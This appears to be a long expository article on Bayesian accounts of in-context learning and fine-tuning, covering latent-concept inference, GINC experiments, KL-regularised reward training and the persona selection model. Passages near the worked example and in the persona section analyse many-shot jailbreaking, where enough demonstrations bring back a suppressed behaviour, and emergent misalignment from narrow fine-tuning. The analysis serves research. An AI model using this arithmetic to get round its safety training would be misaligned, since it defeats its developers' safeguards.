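# Bayesian accounts of in-context learning and fine-tuning as reweighting hidden tasks

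## Learning from prompts and learning from training

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A user can change what the model does by changing the input, for instance by adding a few worked examples, or a developer can train the model further, which changes the numbers inside it. Worked examples take effect at once but only while they remain in the input, whereas further training is slow and lasting. Since 2021, researchers have developed a family of theories in which training on a huge body of text gives the model a probability distribution over hidden tasks or characters, and both worked examples and further training shift that distribution. The theories are called "Bayesian" after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

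### Predicting text, and learning from a prompt

Pretraining is the long first phase of building a model. Developers collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the goal as finding the weights $\theta$ that minimize, on average over documents,

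$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token. Minus the logarithm of a probability is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, and it is lower when the text is likelier.

That objective does not specify tasks, instructions or characters, but a model still has to represent a good deal to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A model cannot continue that story sensibly without some representation of what each of them wants. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model.

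A prompt is the text given to a model, and a demonstration, or shot, is a worked example in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt with two demonstrations, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model, assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The task is to give each person's nationality, and only the demonstrations indicate it.

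In-context learning is a change in behavior caused by the prompt, with the weights unchanged. The prompt changes the activations, the temporary values the network computes on its way to an output. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains that this puzzled people because earlier systems that learned from examples had been trained to do so, while GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next token. The prompts are also unlike ordinary text. A biography goes from a name to a nationality and then perhaps to an occupation, but it does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as these prompts do.

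### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model's weights on chosen data or rewards. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a selected set of example answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version, called DPO, that adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually combine several of these methods. Fine-tuning by any method counts as safety training when the aim is to make a model refuse or avoid harmful behavior.

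*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference these methods make. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

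The base model's ramble can be seen as a reasonable forecast. The prompt could open a quiz answer, a page of scraped web text or an almanac entry, and the model cannot determine which. Bayesian accounts start from this uncertainty about the kind of text.

### Hidden tasks and Bayes' rule

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. In that paper, Xie and colleagues assume that each document is generated by first selecting a latent concept, an unobserved variable such as a task, a topic or a character, and then generating words with probabilities that depend on it. In the example with the names, the latent concept is the short biography, in which a nationality tends to follow a name. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the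 latent concept from the opening lines. If it does the same with a list of demonstrations, it can learn in context without any additional mechanism.

Four terms from probability theory make this exact. Write $c$ for a latent concept, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for whatever comes next.

- The **prior** $p(c)$ is the probability of the latent concept before the prompt comes in.
- The **likelihood** $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability that this latent concept assigns to the observed text.
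- The **posterior** $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the latent concept once the prompt has had its effect. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to prior times likelihood.
- The **posterior predictive** is the forecast of the next item, averaged over latent concepts according to their posterior:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

When the posterior concentrates on a single latent concept, the average over concepts becomes that concept's prediction. The model then behaves as if it had learned the task, although on this account it only identified it. The Stanford AI Lab post calls this "locating" a concept the model acquired in pretraining.

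Zhao describes the inference as amortized, meaning that pretraining finds a good procedure once and each later pass through the network approximates the answer that Bayes' rule would give. The network doesn't need to store a table of priors or work through Bayes' rule explicitly. The prior still matters because something other than the prompt has to favor one rule over another. As Zhao points out, many rules can agree on every demonstration in a finite set and disagree about the next case. For example, two names with their nationalities fit both "give the nationality" and "give the country of birth as an adjective".

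### Evidence that adds up

With only two hypotheses in play, Bayes' rule takes a simpler form. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, notes for a course at MIT, show that new data just multiply the odds by a ratio of likelihoods, the Bayes factor. Their example is Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue that affects about 1 person in 15,000. Some 70% of people with the disease have at least one of its typical eye problems, against 7% of everyone else, so finding an eye problem multiplies the odds by 10. A certain flexibility of the wrist multiplies them by another 9. A patient with both signs has odds ninety times higher than before and still, because the starting odds were so low, only about a 0.6% chance of having the disease. (Orloff and Bloom do not vouch for the medical figures.)

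Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a target concept $c$, an alternative $c'$ and demonstrations $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{p(c \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(c' \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}}_{\text{posterior log-odds}} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')}}_{\text{prior log-odds}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{p(x_i \mid c')}}_{\text{summed evidence}}.$$

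The sum is valid only if the demonstrations are independent given the latent concept, which is an approximation for real prompts. Xie and colleagues include error terms in their proof for the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, and their result holds when the information in each demonstration outweighs those errors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) start from the same split between prior odds and evidence in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, where they model how a language model's behavior changes with prompt length.

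### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has two candidate tasks, a target and an alternative. Each demonstration shows an answer that has probability 0.9 under the target task and 0.3 under the alternative. The questions are equally likely under both tasks, so only the answers affect the odds, and each demonstration multiplies the odds of the target by 0.9/0.3 = 3. The target's prior probability is 1 in 1,000, so its starting odds are 1 to 999.

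After 6 demonstrations the odds have grown by a factor of $3^6 = 729$, to 729 to 999, and the target's posterior is 0.42. The posterior predictive weights the two tasks by their posteriors, which gives the next answer a probability of 0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.3, or about 0.55. After 12 demonstrations the odds are about 532 to 1, so the alternative has almost no weight and the next answer has probability 0.90.

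Now make the prior 1 in 1,000,000 and leave everything else alone.

| Demonstrations | Posterior of target, prior 1 in 1,000 | Probability of next answer | Posterior of target, prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Probability of next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.000001 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.32 | 0.00003 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.0007 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.019 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
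| 15 | above 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 18 | above 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

Both forecasts stay near 0.30 for a while, climb steeply and then level off at 0.90. Every demonstration adds log 3 to the log-odds of the target task. The climb is steep only in the middle because the forecast barely moves when the target task is much less or much more likely than the alternatives.

The smaller prior delays the rise in the target's probability without changing how high or how steeply it rises. The target reaches even odds after about 6.3 demonstrations with the larger prior and 12.6 with the smaller one, so making it a thousand times less probable adds only about six demonstrations. Researchers have applied this kind of arithmetic to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a suppressed behavior returns when a prompt contains many demonstrations of it.

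A demonstration can also lower the odds of the target task. If there are only two possible answers, a demonstration of the opposite answer has probability 0.1 under the target and 0.7 under the alternative, so it divides the odds by 7. This cancels the effect of nearly two of the earlier demonstrations.

### The unifying claim

The Bayesian account gives prompts and training each a term in the log-odds formula. Pretraining gives the model its latent concepts, the text each of them predicts, and a prior over them. A prompt adds evidence, while fine-tuning shifts the prior and leaves each concept's predictions unchanged. In the worked example, safety training that lowered the target task's prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 would leave the task in the model, but a prompt would need about six more demonstrations to bring it out. This is consistent with treating training examples as evidence,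 as Marks and colleagues do in the persona selection model, where the latent concept is a character. Bayes' rule can be applied in stages, with the posterior from one stage serving as the prior for the next.

Two parts of this claim are in dispute. The first is that in-context learning is inference over tasks. Zhao sets out a rival account in which the network's layers carry out something like a learning algorithm on the demonstrations, such as a few steps of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data a little at a time. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart because a sensible learning algorithm and Bayes' rule give identical answers in some simple problems. For example, in linear prediction with normally distributed weights and noise, the Bayesian forecast is the same as that of ridge regression, a textbook fitting method. Another objection is that language models'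 forecasts break rules that any Bayesian forecaster must obey. *AutoElicit* (2024), which is about getting prior knowledge out of language models for use in statistics, reports that argument and treats the question as one to test task by task.

The other disputed part is that fine-tuning *only* reweights. A formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* seems at first to settle this in the claim's favor. Rafailov and colleagues consider fine-tuning that maximizes a reward $r$ with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for the starting model's probabilities and $p_{\text{new}}$ for those of the ideal result. Then

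$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to": the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. That is an old probability times a factor, just as in Bayes' rule. But the formula reweights whole answers, and latent concepts appear nowhere in it. It is also too accommodating. Take almost any fine-tuned model that gives some probability to the same answers as the original, and there is a reward function for which that model is the ideal result. So "fine-tuning reweights" is close to empty when it is about answers. It rules something out only as a statement about latent concepts whose own predictions stay fixed.

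The claim that fine-tuning only reweights tasks the model has already learned could well be false. In Bayesian updating, a latent concept with a prior of zero stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt holds. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) makes a related point with a mathematical model of the two methods, in which in-context learning can move the language model only in directions that the learned prior supports, whereas supervised fine-tuning updates the parameters themselves. Practitioners disagree about the empirical question of whether real fine-tuning uses that freedom to build anything new. Lambert favors what he calls the elicitation view, that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. He rejects the stronger hypothesis that such training does little more than teach a model style and format. He expects even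 the elicitation view to hold only for lighter training recipes, now that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing used to train the most capable models.

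## The view that prompts reveal a hidden task

The best argument for the Bayesian account starts from the training objective. If a network trains on sequences from many tasks, and training rewards only good prediction of the next item, then the best possible network's predictions exactly match those given by Bayes' rule. Researchers at DeepMind worked this out a year before GPT-3 appeared, for small networks and tasks like coin tossing. They called this kind of training meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

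### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

The derivation appears in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Training sequences arise in two steps. A generator picks a task $c$ with probability $p(c)$, then produces a sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ with probability $p(x \mid c)$. The network receives the sequence but not the identity of the task. Let $q(x)$ be the probability the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its forecasts for each item in turn. Its expected loss is

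$$L(q) = \sum_c p(c) \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\bigl[-\log q(x)\bigr].$$

The bracket does not depend on $c$, so we can add up over tasks first. Writing $p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x \mid c)$ for the overall probability of a sequence,

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

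Training can do nothing about the entropy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $q = p$. The forecast for the next item then follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{\le t})}{p(x_{<t})} = \sum_c \frac{p(c)\,p(x_{<t} \mid c)}{p(x_{<t})}\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) = \sum_c p(c \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c),$$

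where $x_{<t}$ stands for the items before the $t$-th. The last expression is the posterior predictive. Bayes' rule came in only as a way of rearranging a fraction.

Take coins as an example. For each training sequence the generator picks a coin whose chance of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and tosses it repeatedly. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best forecast for heads is

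$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^7 (1-\theta)^3 \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^7 (1-\theta)^3 \, d\theta} = \frac{8}{12}.$$

In general, the probability that the next toss is heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Counting gives the same answer, since about two thirds of the training sequences that open with those ten tosses continue with heads. So a network that learns only how often each continuation follows an opening will predict heads with probability 8/12. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered", because tasks that make an opening likely produce more of the sequences with that opening, in the proportion given by Bayes' rule.

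The training data determine the prior here. If the generator mostly produces coins biased toward tails, with a density proportional to $(1-\theta)^4$, the same ten tosses give a forecast of 8/16.

The ideal predictor also adapts quickly to rare tasks. The probability it assigns to a sequence $x$ is a sum over tasks, so it is at least $p(c^*)\,p(x \mid c^*)$, the term for the true task $c^*$. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most $-\log p(c^*)$, however long the sequence. This bound is 6.9 nats for a task with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 13.8 nats for one with a prior of 1 in 1,000,000.

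A real network matches the ideal predictor only if some setting of its weights represents that predictor and training finds that setting. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, call these conditions realizability and convergence. They also prove that a model without memory of earlier items cannot in general match the ideal, however large it is. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the prompt serves as the memory.

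### Trained networks against exact answers

Researchers can check whether networks meet these conditions when the tasks are simple enough for them to compute the exact Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses, using only 20 memory cells. An exact predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same internal state. When the researchers plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the theoretical grid of counts.

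*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison more systematic. The researchers trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks, involving coins, three-sided dice and continuous measurements, and on four "bandit" tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. They trained ten networks per task, and each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks' forecasts and winnings were virtually indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian solutions.

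A network could behave like the exact Bayesian solution but use a different method, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their internal states. They gave both the same inputs and fitted a mapping between their states. Translating a network's state into the Bayesian one preserved the output. The reverse translation was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the networks keep details that the exact solution discards, such as the order of the tosses.

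On the bandit tasks, however, even untrained networks often had states that mapped well onto the Bayesian ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives each history a distinct state, so a fitted mapping can recover almost anything from those states. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

A coin with a fixed bias is an easier case than text, which changes topic without notice. Genewein and colleagues used coins whose bias jumps at hidden moments. An exact predictor must then average over every way of dividing the sequence into segments, and efficient algorithms for this exist only under certain assumptions about when the jumps occur. The researchers generated data under two such assumptions and trained five kinds of network, including transformers, on sequences of 256 tosses. Under one assumption, every network in every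 training run matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. Under the other, the best run of each kind was close to optimal, though the simplest network had a slightly larger error.

When Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on jumps that followed a different pattern, those trained under the first assumption did about as well as the exact algorithm built on that assumption. Evidently they had learned that specific prior, including its weaknesses. All the networks lost accuracy as the researchers lengthened the sequences beyond those in training, up to 4,096 tosses. The exact algorithm has no such limit, so the networks had learned an approximation that works in the range they were trained on.

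### Richer priors

The method needs only samples from a prior, not a formula for the posterior. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) used it to build a practical tool called a prior-data fitted network. They wrote a program that generates artificial datasets, hid some of the answers, and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest of the dataset. Given a new dataset, the transformer makes its predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights. This is in-context learning with tables of numbers instead of text.

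Gaussian processes are a standard statistical model of smooth curves, and their exact forecast is known. The transformer's averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to it. Where no exact forecast was available, Müller and colleagues could still rank the approximations by their loss, which equals the KL divergence from the true posterior predictive plus a constant. The transformer came closest to the true posterior predictive and was more than 200 times faster than the alternatives.

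The same approach also worked on real data. With a prior made of random neural networks, the transformer classified rows in 20 datasets after seeing 30 labeled examples from each. On average, it ranked ahead of well-tuned standard methods such as XGBoost, and it took 13 seconds compared with about 20 hours for XGBoost. Random neural networks had not generated these datasets, so a learned prior can be useful even when it is not literally true.

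The widest prior anyone has tried covers all computer programs. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized theory of prediction from the 1960s, each hypothesis is a program, and a program $\ell$ bits long has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. The derivation above implies that such training converges to Solomonoff's predictor in the limit of unlimited data, running time and network capacity.

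No one can compute Solomonoff induction, so no one can measure how close the networks came to it. The paper makes its exact comparison on a narrower family of sequences, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The largest transformers and LSTMs trained on such sequences matched the optimal algorithm. Large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other tasks, which suggests they had learned something general. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) is more pessimistic about the ideal as a target. It cites Sterkenburg's argument that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

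In all these experiments, the prior is fixed in the weights. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) regard this as a limitation, and in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* they train a transformer to infer its prior from the prompt. Each prompt starts with 20 small datasets from tasks that share a prior, followed by a few data points from the task of interest. Solving this exactly requires inferring the prior and then the task. On linear regression with priors like those seen in training, the transformer predicted almost as well as a slow sampling method that was given the correct model. So a prompt can provide information about which tasks are common as well as which task is at hand. A language model's prior over tasks may also change with the prompt, in which case a single fixed list of prior probabilities is too simple a description.

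Two good predictors will agree on easy problems whatever their methods, so agreement there proves little. *Universal priors* (2026) therefore used sets of 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors chosen so that the exact Bayesian estimator itself made sizable errors. The gap between the transformer and that estimator was small compared with those errors. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that, even in a synthetic setting, a ten-layer transformer had more trouble approximating the exact answer as the inputs gained dimensions and the prior gained components. Web text presumably has many of both.

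### Prompts that look unlike pretraining text

Most of these networks were trained and tested on sequences of the same form. A language model's prompts differ in form from its training text, and Xie and colleagues set out to explain how the model can still learn from them.

In this account, each latent concept $c$ is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random at each step and each state produces a token. The concept sets the transition probabilities, and pretraining text is a mixture of documents from many such models. A prompt comes from one concept $c^*$ and consists of $n$ short demonstrations of $k$ tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Unlike in a pretraining document, the hidden state starts afresh at the beginning of each demonstration.

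The proof compares each rival concept $c$ with the true one through the ratio of their likelihoods,

$$\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid c)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid c^*)} = e^{\,n\, r_n(c)},$$

where $r_n(c)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If $r_n(c)$ settles at a negative value, the ratio shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate and the rival drops out of the forecast. Xie and colleagues show that this happens whenever

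$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(c^* \,\|\, c) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up, token by token, the evidence against the rival within one demonstration. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the delimiter and from the unnatural start of a demonstration.

Theевidence and the error terms are both measured per demonstration, so when the error terms are larger, adding demonstrations cannot help, but lengthening them can. Suppose each token carries 0.5 units of evidence and the error terms come to 2. Demonstrations of three tokens supply 1.5, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Demonstrations of five tokens supply 2.5, which leaves at least 0.5 per demonstration, and after 20 demonstrations the rival's likelihood has typically fallen by a factor of at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Because the evidence comes from all the tokens,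 the questions in a prompt are informative too, not only their pairing with answers.

When the condition holds, by the theorem, the model's top answer becomes the best possible answer for the task in the limit of many demonstrations. Xie and colleagues also have weaker results for when the condition fails. In these, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, because a concept that is hard to tell apart from the true one gives similar answers.

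The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The language model must reproduce the pretraining distribution exactly, and the prompt's concept must be among those in pretraining. That concept must allow every transition between hidden states. The delimiter must not strongly favor one concept over another, and the demonstrations' starting states must resemble those that normally follow a delimiter. The theorem also covers only which answer is most probable in the limit, so it does not predict how fast probabilities rise.

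### The GINC dataset

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial language. It is based on a table of tokens with ten entities as rows and ten properties as columns. In an English version, one row might hold Einstein's name, nationality and occupation. Each hidden state is a pair of an entity and a property, and it produces the token in that cell. At each step the entity has a probability of at least 0.9 of staying the same, while the property changes often, in a pattern that the latent concept determines. Under one concept, a name might usually be followed by a nationality, and under another by an occupation.

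GINC has five concepts, all with the same prior probability. The pretraining set has 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each. The prompts contain between 0 and 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, followed by an unfinished one whose last token the network has to predict.

In-context learning emerged, and accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, as the theory predicts. The controls are more informative. When Xie and colleagues pretrained on a single concept, extra demonstrations made no difference. When they pretrained on random text containing every possible transition between tokens, in-context learning failed, so exposure to the transitions was not enough. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts missing from pretraining, as Bayes' rule implies for tasks with a prior of zero.

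Other results fit less neatly. These are the accuracies of four networks with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts of 64 ten-token demonstrations:

| Network | Loss on held-out pretraining text | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicts ordinary GINC text slightly worse than the two larger transformers, yet it is far better at in-context learning, so low loss can't be all that matters. This is probably because the loss is an average over pretraining documents, and prompts are so unlike those documents that errors on them hardly affect the average. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs do well because their structure resembles that of a hidden Markov model. If so, what the network does on unusual inputs depends partly on its architecture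 and not only on the prior in the data.

Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four demonstrations were put in different orders. Adding up independent evidence gives the same total in any order. An exact predictor for GINC would still be somewhat sensitive to order, because under the pretraining distribution the hidden state carries over from one demonstration to the next, but it is hard to tell how much of the variation this explains. Genewein and colleagues point out that Xie and colleagues do not compare their networks with a known optimal algorithm. The GINC results therefore show that a mixture of hidden tasks can produce in-context learning in a trained network, but not how closely that network follows Bayes' rule.

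Xie and colleagues ran one test on a real language model, GPT-3, which had to supply the missing last word of short passages from the LAMBADA dataset. It scored 69.8% after five short demonstrations and 70.7% after five long ones, even though the short ones looked more like the test passages. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but under one percentage point.

### From synthetic tasks to web text

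A model trained on web text minimizes the same loss, so the derivation applies to it. The derivation implies that an ideal model would reproduce the distribution of the text, but not that this distribution has one correct division into hidden tasks. For example, the coin forecast also describes an urn that starts with one ball marked heads and one marked tails, where each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same kind. The chance of heads on the next draw is always (heads + 1)/(draws + 2), and each sequence is as probable as it would be with a coin of unknown, uniformly distributed bias, but the urn has no hidden bias. A network that makes these forecasts could be inferring a latent variable or keeping a tally, and we can't tell which from its outputs.

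The Bayesian account can therefore be proved wrong only if it specifies what the latent concepts are. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers can specify them because they write the generator. Nobody has the generator for web text, so there is no computable optimal predictor to compare a model against. Genewein and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to extending their work to real-world datasets. Researchers must instead rely on indirect checks, such as whether a model's forecasts drift when it reads its own samples.

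The guarantee is also weakest for the kind of prompts used in in-context learning. Ortega and colleagues expect a trained network to match the ideal predictor on the most probable sequences, but a prompt with a hundred demonstrations of one odd task is improbable. The LSTM's better results on GINC suggest that networks with nearly equal loss can perform very differently on such prompts. The results also don't settle what a model does with a task that was absent from pretraining. The small transformer in GINC failed on such tasks, but it had seen only five concepts, and experiments that vary the number of pretraining tasks make the answer less clear.

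Finally, the derivation depends on minimizing log loss over a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning and preference optimization have different objectives, so a model that was a perfect Bayesian forecaster after pretraining may not remain one after this further training.

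## The view that fine-tuning reweights the same hidden tasks

The derivation from the pretraining objective does not cover fine-tuning, so the main reason to think fine-tuning acts on latent concepts is how fine-tuned models generalize.

Marks and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names. On unrelated questions, it could then answer as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. An author who uses such names is far more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century than today, so if the model treats the examples as evidence about their author, its answers about geography should change too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this the inference account. The model revises a latent variable for the kind of author it is modeling, which changes its behavior everywhere because it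 uses that variable everywhere. Bayesian accounts give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave broadly.

Another of their examples is harder to explain as imitation. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data included no demonstrations of this. A Bayesian learner would treat a description of a character and a sample of the character's behavior as evidence about the same thing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites a related finding that fine-tuning on one set of facts can make a model more truthful about unrelated facts, as if the training had raised the probability of a truthful persona.

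These results are good evidence that many behaviors share an internal cause and that fine-tuning can act on it. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule, because any learner with such shared causes would generalize in roughly this way.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, builds a general theory of AI assistants on this reasoning. An assistant works by continuing a dialogue between a user and a character, the Assistant. According to the theory, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it a set of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each training episode, in which the Assistant answers an input $x$ with an output $y$, is evidence. It raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted $y$ and lowers the probability of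 those that predicted the opposite. Marks and colleagues put this in words, but the formula is easy to supply:

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(c)\; p(y \mid x, c),$$

where $c$ is a persona that the Assistant might have. The result is a posterior over Assistant personas. It is still a distribution, so chance and the prompt continue to affect which persona appears in a given conversation. The theory adds that this persona is a key determinant of what the system does, so the way to predict an assistant's behavior is to ask what the Assistant would do.

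Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona explains everything about an assistant's behavior. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in all contexts, that the model always stays in character, or that it simulates the character well.

The persona selection model also allows for fine-tuning to teach new abilities, so it doesn't claim that fine-tuning only reweights personas. For example, no persona from pretraining knows the format that Anthropic's models use to call software tools. According to the persona selection model, training teaches the language model that the Assistant knows this format. In the formula above, this changes $p(y \mid x, c)$, the persona's own predictions, rather than the persona's probability. The persona selection model is therefore a weaker claim than pure reweighting, which makes it easier to believe and harder to refute. *Characterizing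 the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also points out that the theory does not predict how coherent a persona fine-tuning will produce.

Marks and colleagues interpret the demonstrations in many-shot jailbreaking as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests. By the log-odds arithmetic of the worked example, training that only lowers the compliant persona's prior can increase the number of demonstrations needed to produce the behavior but cannot rule it out. This interpretation does not yet test the theory, because it fits any curve that rises with the number of demonstrations.

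Marks and colleagues do not claim these ideas as their own. They credit Andreas (2022), who argued that a language model can infer properties of the agent that produced a text, and janus (2022), a pseudonymous writer who described language models as simulators of characters. They also credit later work by Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, Byrnes, and nostalgebraist. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues had already asked whether reinforcement learning amounts to a Bayesian update of the pretrained model, a question on which there is an exact result.

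### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training needs a penalty besides the reward. If training maximizes expected reward alone, the ideal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even when the reward function captures human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarization and other tasks, where models produced less fluent and less varied text.

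The usual remedy is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With it, the objective for a fixed prompt is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}).$$

The optimum is the reweighted model from *Direct Preference Optimization*, $p^*(y) = p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, with $Z$ as the rescaling constant. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging, $r(y) = \beta \log p^*(y) - \beta \log p_{\text{old}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substitute this into the objective and the terms in $p_{\text{old}}$ cancel:

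$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term is a constant, so the objective is highest when $p = p^*$. The old model plays the role of the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ plays the role of the likelihood. For two answers $y$ and $y'$,

$$\log \frac{p^*(y)}{p^*(y')} = \log \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y')} + \frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\beta}.$$

A reward advantage of $\beta \log 3$ therefore shifts the log-odds as much as one demonstration does in the earlier example. A small $\beta$ makes the reward count as strong evidence, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the collapse returns.

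To connect this reweighting of answers with personas, write the old model as a mixture, $p_{\text{old}}(y) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(y \mid c)$, and let $Z_c$ be the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the answers that concept $c$ produces. Then

$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; \sum_c \underbrace{p(c)\, Z_c}_{\text{new weight}} \;\underbrace{\frac{p(y \mid c)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_c}}_{\text{new predictions}}.$$

The optimum gives more weight to concepts whose answers earn high rewards. But it also changes what each concept predicts, unless all of that concept's answers earn the same reward.

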